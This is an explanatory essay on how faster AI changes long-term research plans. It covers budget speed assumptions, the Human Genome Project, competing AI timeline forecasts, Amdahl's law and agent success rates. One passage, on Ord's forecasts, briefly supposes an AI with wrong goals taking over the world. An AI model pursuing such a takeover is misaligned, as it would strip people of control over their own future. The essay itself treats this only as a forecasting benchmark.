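# When AI speeds up science: which long-term research plans become obsolete, and how to plan for it

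## What a research plan assumes about speed and cost

A long-term research plan sets out what a laboratory, agency or company intends to study over several years, in what order, with how many people and at what cost. Funders use it to decide whether to pay for the work, and universities hire staff based on it. A typical grant runs for a few years, but the largest programmes have planned for fifteen.

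Every research plan contains speed assumptions, which are figures for how long a kind of work takes or what it costs per unit, such as a year and a half to write a piece of software or $100 for a blood test. Planners could once take most of these figures from the previous project. That has become riskier because artificial intelligence (AI) has sharply cut the time needed for some kinds of work but not others, and nobody writing a five-year plan at the end of 2026 knows how large those cuts will be by 2031.

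### The parts of a plan

*Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides the pricing of a large programme into twelve steps, and the core steps apply to a research project of any size. The planner first fixes the scope, meaning what the project will have delivered when it ends, and splits it into pieces small enough to price. Each kind of work, such as design, coding, experiment or review, is a stage. A stage needs people, whose time planners count in staff-years or person-months, and things with a unit cost, such as chemicals or supercomputer hours. Multiplying quantities by prices gives the budget. The end date depends on the order of the stages. Some can run side by side and others have to wait, and the longest chain of stages that wait on one another gives the shortest time in which the team can finish.

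GAO warns in *Global and Element-Specific Ground Rules and Assumptions* that someone outside the project often sets the completion date before anyone has checked whether the team can meet it.

Most speed assumptions enter a plan when the estimator collects data. GAO sensibly wants estimates to be based on data from comparable past programmes, but this also builds old speeds into new plans. The guide does allow for changing tools. GAO wants estimators to set some assumptions, including those about technology, separately for each piece of work, and it considers these assumptions the most uncertain part of an estimate. It adds that estimators who never test what happens when one of these assumptions fails will not fully understand their own cost and schedule.

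### A five-year budget, line by line

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lets some applicants request up to $250,000 a year without a detailed budget, according to NIH's *Develop Your Budget*. The limit applies to the project's direct costs, and the institution's overheads are added on top.

A hypothetical study at that limit would have $1.25 million over five years. Its team wants to know which substances in the blood give early warning that a patient's kidneys are failing. It will enrol 300 people with mild kidney disease and see each of them every six months for three years, which makes seven visits each and 2,100 in all. Setup and ethics committee approval take six months, and recruitment takes another twelve. The last visit falls in month 54, leaving six months for the final analysis.

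| Budget line | Quantity | Cost | Speed assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | 12 person-months | $192,000 | One day a week is enough to run the study |
| Programmer | 18 person-months | $162,000 | The software that collects and cleans the records takes a year and a half to write |
| Research nurse | 30 person-months | $240,000 | A visit takes two hours, paperwork included |
| Statistician | 30 person-months | $240,000 | The analysis takes one person two and a half years |
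| Junior researcher | 12 person-months | $96,000 | Reading the literature and writing the papers takes a year |
| Blood tests | 2,100 | $210,000 | A test costs $100 throughout |
| Computing, travel, publication, patients' expenses | | $110,000 | Computing needs stay as they are |

Staff account for 74% of the total, which is typical. Personnel often make up 65–80% of the money applicants request, according to UTHealth's *NIH Budgets*, a guide for applicants at a Texas university. So most of a grant's assumptions about speed are in its staff time, where they are hard to see. In the short budget format, the applicant lists each person's role and number of person-months. An entry such as "Statistician, 30 person-months" looks like a staffing decision, but it depends on an assumption about how fast the statistical work will go.

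The review process gives applicants some reason to keep the old figures. NIH tells them that reviewers will compare the person-months requested with their own expectations, and that a large over- or underestimate suggests a poor grasp of the work. Reviewers presumably base those expectations on past projects, so an applicant who requests six months of statistics when everyone else requests thirty would need to justify the difference. But NIH does not expect anyone to predict spending perfectly five years ahead, and it lets grant holders move money between budget lines within limits, though a change of scope can require written permission.

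Now suppose that AI tools cut the programming, statistics, reading and writing to a third of the planned time. This work falls from sixty person-months to twenty, which saves $332,000, over a quarter of the study's budget, before paying for the tools. But the team finishes only four months early, in month 56 instead of month 60, because only the final analysis gets shorter, from six months to two. The rest of the schedule is spent waiting for committee approval, volunteers and kidney outcomes.

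### Four terms for what AI does to a plan

Work is compressible if its duration or cost falls as AI improves, as with the programmer's eighteen months. Fixed-duration work takes a length of time set by nature, law or people, like the three years for which the nurse follows each patient. In the kidney study, the follow-up is also the bottleneck, the stage that limits the pace of the whole project, so the large saving in staff time shortened the study by only four months. Plenty of work mixes the two types. An AI system might write up a visit for the nurse, but the patient still has to come in and give blood.

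A project is overtaken when someone else reaches its main goal first by a faster method. Another group would overtake the kidney study if it found the same warning signs in year two by using AI to analyze blood samples and records that hospitals already held. Planned work is obsolete when finishing it would no longer be worth the remaining cost, even if no rival has appeared. For example, an archive that has paid people to type up half of its handwritten ledgers may find that software can read the other half for a few dollars, which makes the remaining typing obsolete.

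A project whose goal has been overtaken may still have plenty worth finishing, because obsolescence applies to particular pieces of the remaining work. The question of what was still worth finishing arose for the effort to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it in code that a computer can check line by line.

### What AI agents did in research by late 2026

Most of this change comes from AI agents. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an agent as a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The user gives it a goal and a set of tools, and it plans its own steps, runs several lines of work in parallel, corrects its errors, and can query databases or write and run code. By mid-2026 researchers were using agents for literature searches, data cleaning, analysis, grant proposals and a great deal of programming. They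 also used them to suggest hypotheses and to search large sets of candidate designs for the best ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for the company's agents when they monitored the training of AI models unaided, and 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

AI tends to shorten the search for a hypothesis but not the experiments that test it, as one case in Google DeepMind's account shows. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria spread their resistance. In 2024, before the team had published, he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent. Two days later it returned five possible explanations, with his own ranked first. Penadés thought that having the idea at the start would have saved years, but he could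 tell it was right only because his laboratory had already done the experiments.

### The Human Genome Project

Planners faced this problem well before modern AI. In 1990 the US government and partners abroad began the Human Genome Project to read the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical units, or bases, in human DNA. The joint plan of NIH and the Department of Energy (DOE), *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), set a budget of about $200 million a year for about 15 years, which comes to about $3 billion, or a dollar for each base. Green recalls in *25th Anniversary of the Launch of the Human Genome Project* (2015) that many participants doubted they could meet either the budget or the schedule.

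Reading one base of DNA cost $3 to $5 in 1990, according to Human Genome News' *Joint Sequencing Working Group To Study Research Priorities* (1990), so the sequence alone would have cost the Human Genome Project $9 billion to $15 billion at that year's prices. The plan depended on sequencing getting much cheaper, and the agencies running the project wrote into it a target of well below $1 a base within five years. They also funded work to reach that target, and in the early years the project put much of its effort into better methods, seeking a 10- to 20-fold gain in efficiency, as DOE's *Human Genome Research* describes.

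For years, the Human Genome Project appeared to be making little progress. In the autumn of 1998, eight years after it began, it had finished about 6% of the human sequence.

By then the public project had a rival, Celera Genomics, a new company that announced in May 1998 that it would sequence most of the genome in three years. The public project first built detailed maps of the DNA and then sequenced one mapped region after another. Celera skipped the mapping, broke the whole genome into random fragments, read them and then put them in order, according to *1998*, from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran its share of the project. John Sulston, who led the British effort, recalled in *The Common Thread* (2002) that the project's leaders gathered a few days after the announcement in "various stages of shock, anger and despair".

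That autumn the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Celera's role in this is less clear than the usual account suggests. Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* says the project's leaders were caught off guard and spent the summer rethinking their schedule. NHGRI's official release, *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), attributes the new plan to a year and a half of consultation, which must have begun before Celera existed. Both can be true if the review was already under way when Celera's announcement gave it a deadline. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence essentially complete in April 2003.

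Sequencing cost less per base than the Human Genome Project had assumed. DOE's *Research Goals* lists a final target of under 25 cents per finished base and a result, in November 2002, of under 9 cents. The total cost was much closer to plan. NHGRI puts the US share at about $2.7 billion over some 13 years, against the $3 billion and 15 years originally projected. Its *Human Genome Project FAQ* gives the $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so the amount actually spent was higher. Cheaper sequencing had a limited effect on the total because reading the human sequence was a modest part of the work. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and the finishing about $150 million. Much of the rest went on developing the technology, mapping, sequencing other organisms, ethics research and management. A planner who had foreseen nine-cent sequencing in 1990 could not have cut the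 budget in proportion, and without the spending on methods the price might not have fallen so far.

Several of the public project's deliverables kept their value whoever won the race. They included its maps, and the genetic map, finished in 1994, had twice as many markers as planned. Celera used many of the public project's resources, and critics cited in yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* say it could not have finished in three years without the public data. The project also delivered the genomes of yeast, a worm and a fruit fly, and a catalogue of 3.7 million points where people's DNA varies, against a goal of 100,000. The slow finishing stage was also worthwhile, since it cut the number of gaps from more than 150,000 in the draft to fewer than 400 in the 2003 version, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The methods of the day could not sequence the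 last 8% of the genome, which another consortium did not complete until 2022.

### Too little progress, or too much

A planner can expect too little or too much of AI. One who expects too little overpays for work that has become cheap, and another group may overtake them. In the kidney study, this would mean paying for all 48 person-months of programming and statistics while another group uses agents to find the same markers. A planner who expects too much leaves out necessary work that AI then fails to do.

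The second mistake is easy to make because the optimistic case is strong. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI will nearly eliminate theory as a bottleneck in science and reduce the labour of reading the literature almost to zero. It cites a project in which thousands of OpenAI's agents went through an atlas of gene disruptions in the mouse brain, work that the company's researchers thought would take people months to a year. A planner who accepts all of this should reduce the lines for reading and analysis but leave the nurse's line unchanged. In the mouse project, the agents' findings served to choose the next experiments, which someone still had to do.

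Google DeepMind, which has reason to be optimistic about AI agents, argues that the cost of generating ideas is falling faster than the cost of testing them, and that even automated laboratories cannot make a cell line grow faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where AI can propose many new drug molecules but testing remains slow and expensive.

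The two mistakes also differ in how easily a team can repair them. If the kidney study's team budgets too much for programming, it can move the money in year two. If it budgets too little, it can hire someone late and lose some months. But if it drops the follow-up visits because its leaders expect a model to predict how the patients will fare, and the model turns out to need measurements from those visits, the team would have to enrol new patients and start the three years again.

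## Choosing the AI forecasts to plan with

A planner has to judge how fast AI will improve over the life of the plan. Forecasters define the decisive moment differently, and their published forecasts put it anywhere from 2027 to the 2040s. None of these forecasts predicts how long a research project will take, so the planner has to estimate that too.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2045

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose for research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a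 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their main reason is a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They extended the new trends by several methods and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

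Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence because it might help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

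Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Many of that month's revisions were reactions to the METR report, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

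Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects automation to take much longer. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Erdil explained his reasoning in 2025. Jobs that people can do remotely pay roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and he assumes AI would earn that much by doing all of them. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average past rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also doubts that AI can greatly accelerate its own development, because AI research needs computing power and data for experiments as well as researchers.

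AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than forecasters expected, which counts against the slowdown. The second argument has held up better. Erdil considered a tenfold acceleration unlikely, and the 1.7-times speed-up at one company is far below that.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the AI Futures Project on a different point. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Where slow clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they think the next step is to ask whether different rules or methods could make the trials quicker. A planner should ask this too, because the length of some fixed-duration work is set only by rules, which can change during a fifteen-year programme.

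### How earlier forecasts did

Todd (2026), a writer on AI who was one of the forecasters, scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

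| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
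| Longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about AI progress on the FrontierMath benchmark and still underestimated it by a wide margin. He blames this partly on misreading low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one. A colleague who dismisses a tool because it managed only one task in twenty last year may be making the same mistake.

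Earlier forecasts missed too. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when developers would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the date now looks about twenty years too late, even though most of her premises have held up, including the unpopular one that progress would come mainly from more computing power.

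Forecasters have sometimes had to move their dates back, too. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* team found progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, and moved the likely arrival of human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032. In April they shortened their forecasts again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, twelve weeks before the jump to 2027, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

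A planner should assume only to some extent that progress will again be faster than the forecasts. The five misses in the table have a common cause. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, and everything that depended on it arrived early. Forecasters have since adjusted. Todd thinks his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected for this at the end of 2025, so a planner who speeds up a forecast from November 2026 may be correcting the same error twice.

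People underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but most of them expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. A research plan needs estimates of both kinds, because it uses AI tools to produce results in the world. This record is a good reason to take very fast progress in the tools seriously, but it gives much less reason to shorten the schedule for a whole project.

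### The argument for a century of progress in a decade

Some forecasters think faster tools will lead to much faster science. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most detailed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument has five steps:

1. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year.
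2. AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. The computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of a given ability gets about ten times more efficient each year, which multiplies to 25.
3. These trends continue at least until AI contributes as much research effort as people do.
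4. From then on, AI determines how fast the total grows.
5. That much extra effort makes technology advance at least ten times faster than it did over the past century.

The fourth step would be sudden. If people and AI each supply 1 unit of research effort at the point of equality, the total is 2. A year later people would supply 1.04 units and AI 25, making the total about thirteen times larger. A year before equality, AI would have supplied only about a twenty-fifth as much as people did. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a planner who waits for AI to make a large contribution before adjusting the plan will have about a year's notice.

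Critics have objected that the first two steps treat people and AI differently. The AI figure includes gains from more computing power and better methods, while the human figure leaves out most such gains, although scientists also get better computers and instruments every year. The objection is fair, but it affects the result less than it seems to. If human effort grew by 20% a year instead of 4%, total effort would still grow thirteenfold in the year after AI effort matched human effort.

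A second, more serious objection is that the two numbers that multiply to 25 depend on each other, because investors pay for more computing power when they expect models to keep improving. If improvement slowed, spending would probably slow as well. If efficiency rose only threefold a year and computing power by only 50%, AI effort would grow 4.5-fold a year, and total effort would less than triple in the first year. That would still be an extraordinary change for science, though the promised century of progress would take longer.

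The argument is also weaker for some kinds of research than for others, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say. They expect the largest gains in fields where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. The planners of a particle accelerator and of a mathematics institute could both accept the whole argument and still need very different schedules.

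### From AI capability to research output

Forecasts of AI capability predict what a model can do when tested, but how much research a team finishes also depends on several other factors.

METR's best-known chart tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending this chart gives the wrong answer for real research, because benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the extended charts imply. The gap widened between June and October 2026, as the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

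This may not contradict METR's report, because the two concern different companies. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, and Naam uses little or no data from there. Companies may differ, or a company's overall progress may speed up even while its agents fail at most long tasks. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

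Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see the same gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In the first round of the CRUX project, they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation. This test is the most relevant one for a planner because research projects are open-ended. It covered only one generation of agents, and the team plans to repeat it with newer ones.

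People also take time to adopt AI tools after they become available. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish advances in AI methods, the products companies build on them, and the adoption of those products. Each moves at its own speed, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades. A research group faces similar delays on a smaller scale, because it has to get access to the tools and permission to use them on its data, and learn when to trust them. AI companies also use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, so a measured speed-up at Anthropic comes earlier than the same speed-up in a hospital laboratory.

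If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 and did the kidney study's final analysis instantly, the schedule would be only 10% shorter, because the rest of the project would still have to be done. A better AI forecast would not change that figure, which depends on how the study's stages fit together.

To turn a forecast of AI capabilities into a forecast of research output, a planner also needs to estimate how well the tools do on the team's own tasks, how long the team will take to adopt them, how much checking the tools' work will need, and which stages will still hold up the project.

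### Planning with a range of dates

A single date is a poor basis for a plan because forecasters disagree widely and revise their forecasts often. Ord makes this case in an essay for Forethought, written before METR's report came out. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress and, if its goals were wrong, to take over the world. His median is 2038, but he thinks the median is of little use without the range around it. He puts an 80% chance on the true date being between 3 and 100 years away.

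Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. The second is that forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental work, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. A policymaker who heard "2030" would probably have imagined something between 2029 and 2031.

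Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits the plan. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, since the experts also consider that possible. He also warns against waiting until the uncertainty clears up, because by then it will probably be too late to do much.

Ord recommends hedging by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, since people are least prepared for them. He also defends long projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he saw about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would come within that time. That left a good chance that the book would matter, so he no longer thought the risk was a strong argument against writing one. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training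 doctoral students.

The November revisions weaken some of Ord's numbers. Kokotajlo now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Ord's 1 in 5 for the next five years looks low. But experts still disagree, which is Ord's main reason for a wide range. Even the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for the automation of white-collar work before 2028 leaves at least a 35% chance that it doesn't happen by then. Mowshowitz, who puts a lot of weight on 2027, similarly thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

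### Three speeds of progress

Three cases are enough for most plans: AI progress stalls, continues steadily or becomes very fast. They are easier to use in a budget meeting than a full probability distribution. The planner describes what the team could do with AI by the end of the plan in each case, gives the case a weight, and writes down what would change that weight. The weights in this table are an example for a five-year plan starting in 2027.

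| Speed | What it means for the team | Weight | What would raise the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Models stay about as capable as in late 2026, but more people learn to use them | 15% | Several new models in a row do no better on the team's own tasks, or governments agree to limit training |
| Steady | Models keep improving at roughly their pace since 2024, and checking and adoption lag behind | 50% | Success on real research tasks keeps rising gradually, in line with the last two years |
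| Very fast | Within about three years, AI can do nearly all the team's compressible work | 35% | Expert reviewers accept papers that agents produced alone, or an outside auditor publishes full evidence of a large speed-up |

Even if AI progress stalled, existing tools would keep spreading through laboratories for years, so the planner should not go back to 2022 assumptions about the speed of research.

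The 35% comes from two forecasts. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is likely, which might mean 60%. That forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so the planner has to account for one. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the 60% falls to 48%. Ord's figure for the next five years was 20%. The average of 48% and 20% is 34%, which rounds to 35%. This is a rough guess because neither forecaster was predicting exactly what the table describes, but a reviewer can see how it was calculated and dispute any step. The weight for a stall is lower than the 20% for a slowdown because some slowdowns would only bring very fast progress back to a steady pace.

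The last column lists signposts, which are observable events that show an assumption is failing. Choosing them in advance makes them harder to explain away later. Deciding roughly how much each one should count also helps. Suppose the planner thinks an auditor's report of a large speed-up would be twice as likely if progress is very fast as in either of the other cases. When the report appears, the planner doubles the 35 for very fast progress to 70 and leaves the 50 for steady progress and the 15 for a stall unchanged. Dividing each number by their sum, 135, gives new probabilities of 52% for very fast, 37% for steady and 11% for a stall.

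A new date from a single forecasting group should usually move the weights less than this. A plan that copied the AI Futures Project's central dates during 2026 would have switched to later dates in February, earlier ones in April and much earlier ones in November. The research team's own tests are better evidence. If the team gives each new generation of models the same few tasks from its project, such as cleaning a batch of patient records, it will learn how fast the tools are improving at the work it has to do.

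The three weights describe AI progress in general, so the planner still has to estimate how much each stage of the project would speed up in each case.

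## Estimating how much each stage of a project speeds up

Suppose a 60-month project consists of 12 months of design, 18 of code and analysis, 24 of experiments and 6 of review, done one after the other. Its planner expects AI to make design 4 times faster, code and analysis 10 times faster and experiments 1.2 times faster, and to leave review as slow as before. Dividing each stage's length by its speed-up gives 3, 1.8, 20 and 6 months, or 30.8 months in total. The whole project would be a little less than twice as fast, even though half of the original schedule would speed up at least 4 times.

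### The stage formula

The same sum works for any project if the planner enters each stage as a share of the total time:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share 1 / speed-up 1 + share 2 / speed-up 2 + …)

The overall speedup for the 60-month project is 1 / (0.2/4 + 0.3/10 + 0.4/1.2 + 0.1/1), or 1.95. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. Blekhman applies the law to research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, noting that if AI makes 5% of a project's timeline a hundred times faster, the project gets less than 5% shorter.

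Stages that AI cannot speed up limit how short a project can get. If design, code and analysis took no time, but experiments and review went at their old speed, the project would still take 30 months. A small speedup of a long stage can therefore save more time than a huge speedup of a short one. Starting from the 30.8-month schedule, instantaneous design and coding would save another 4.8 months, while making the experiments twice as fast instead of 1.2 times as fast would save eight.

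Each stage's share must be its share of calendar time. In the kidney study from the first section, AI saved forty person-months but shortened the schedule by only four months, because most of the staff work ran alongside the patients' visits. Where stages overlap, the formula applies only to the longest chain of stages in which each must wait for the one before it. Each stage's speed-up should also reflect the tools available when the work is done. A five-year project usually analyses its data in the last year, so its analysis may speed up far more than its design.

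### Weak links, and tasks that can replace one another

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a more general version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat output as the product of many tasks, some of which machines can do, and ask how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Applied to a project's stages, their formula becomes:

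overall speed-up = (share 1 × speed-up 1^ρ + share 2 × speed-up 2^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily tasks replace one another. Its maximum is 1. When it is below zero, the tasks are "weak links", meaning that a slow one holds back the rest however fast they become. With the gains from the 60-month project, different values of ρ give very different results.

| How far tasks can replace one another | ρ | Overall speed-up | If design and code also became instantaneous |
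|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | minus infinity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A little | −1 | 1.95 | 2.3 |
| Moderately | 0 | 2.8 | No limit |
| Completely | 1 | 4.4 | No limit |

When ρ is −1, the result matches the stage formula, which suits a team that finishes one stage before starting the next. The top row suits a laboratory where separate groups work side by side and pass results along, because the laboratory's output can grow no faster than that of its slowest group.

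Aghion, Jones and Jones connect weak links to a pattern that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Industries that become more productive get cheaper and shrink as a share of the economy, so spending shifts towards industries that don't. Similarly, within a project, experiments and review took up half of the original 60 months but take up 84% of the new schedule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expects that tasks that are hard to automate will fill more of its researchers' time, and that these tasks and computing power could limit the pace of its research.

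A slow stage delays a project less when something else can do part of its job. A simulation may replace some experiments, and existing hospital records may replace data from some new patients. Better planning can also reduce the number of experiments needed, which is the main argument of *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) for using AI even where experiments limit the speed of research. AI can compare all the earlier results with the competing hypotheses and use them to design a better next experiment. If this halved the number of experiments in the 60-month project, the schedule would fall from 30.8 months to 20.8.

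It helps to ask what each slow stage is for. If its experiments are meant to find a good design among many, smarter search can shorten it a lot. If a regulator requires a two-year trial, or the question is what happens to people over two years, better planning won't shorten the two years.

### Queues between stages

Speeding up an early stage can just lengthen the queue at a later one. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 candidate molecules a month, and AI raises the number its chemists propose from about 10 a month to 80. The backlog then grows by 70 a month. After a year, 840 molecules are waiting, and testing them would take seven years even if the chemists proposed no more.

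The extra candidates are still useful if the team can tell which ones to test. Suppose one molecule in fifty works. A laboratory that tests ten at random each month then finds a working one about every five months. If AI can rank the 80 candidates well enough that one in ten of the ones it ranks highest works, the same laboratory finds about one a month. The value of the queue therefore depends on the quality of the ranking, which the planner should test on old candidates whose results the team knows.

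*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) sensibly suggests choosing which tests to run first by weighing how plausible the idea is, what the test costs, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. A test that rules out a whole line of later work can be worth running first even if its result is uninteresting.

These queues have already appeared. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. According to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), the scientists reported spending a lot of time verifying AI output, and nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI isn't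 yet good at still limit discovery. The survey doesn't measure how long the queues are or how many of the waiting hypotheses deserve a test.

### From success rates to speed-ups

Companies usually publish how often an AI agent succeeds at a task, whereas a plan needs to know how much time the agent saves. The planner can convert one into the other with an assumption about checking. Suppose a person checks everything the agent does and redoes each failed task from scratch. Then:

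speed-up = 1 / (checking time + failure rate)

Here checking time is a fraction of the time the task used to take. For a three-hour task with a half-hour check, it is one sixth.

OpenAI has published the most useful rates so far, because they cover different kinds of research work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories of work. The table applies the half-hour check to all of them and assumes that every task took three hours.

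| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate | Speed-up with a half-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% | 2.7 |
| Communicating results | 69% | 2.1 |
| Analysis | 58% | 1.7 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 1.4 |
| Launching a training run | 35% | 1.2 |
| Code that runs finished models for users | 25% | 1.1 |

These speed-up estimates are rough. They are too low where a failed attempt contains useful parts, or where people give the agent only the tasks it does well. They are too high where checking takes longer than half an hour. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. Even an agent that never failed would speed up the work here by at most a factor of six, because someone would still spend half an hour checking each result.

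The tenfold speed-up for code and analysis in the 60-month project looks ambitious beside these numbers. It would require checking and redoing work to take less than a tenth of the old working time combined. A planner can reasonably use a factor of ten for work that starts in 2029, but should call it a forecast.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that is right, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is an opinion from people at a company that sells the agents, but it falls within the range in the table.

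None of these figures measures research progress. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting, though it had also given its researchers more computing power. Its own index of model capabilities rose by 16.4 points in a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured across the industry since late 2024. The two indexes combine different tests, so the comparison is loose. Even so, the amount of agent work grew greatly, while results seem to have improved only modestly. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast suggests a larger gain, and it has the advantage of measuring the output of the whole process, including the slow stages.

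### What the tools cost

Agents also cost money to run. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up from about $600 in mid-August. At that rate, one person would spend the kidney study's $250,000 annual budget in about five months.

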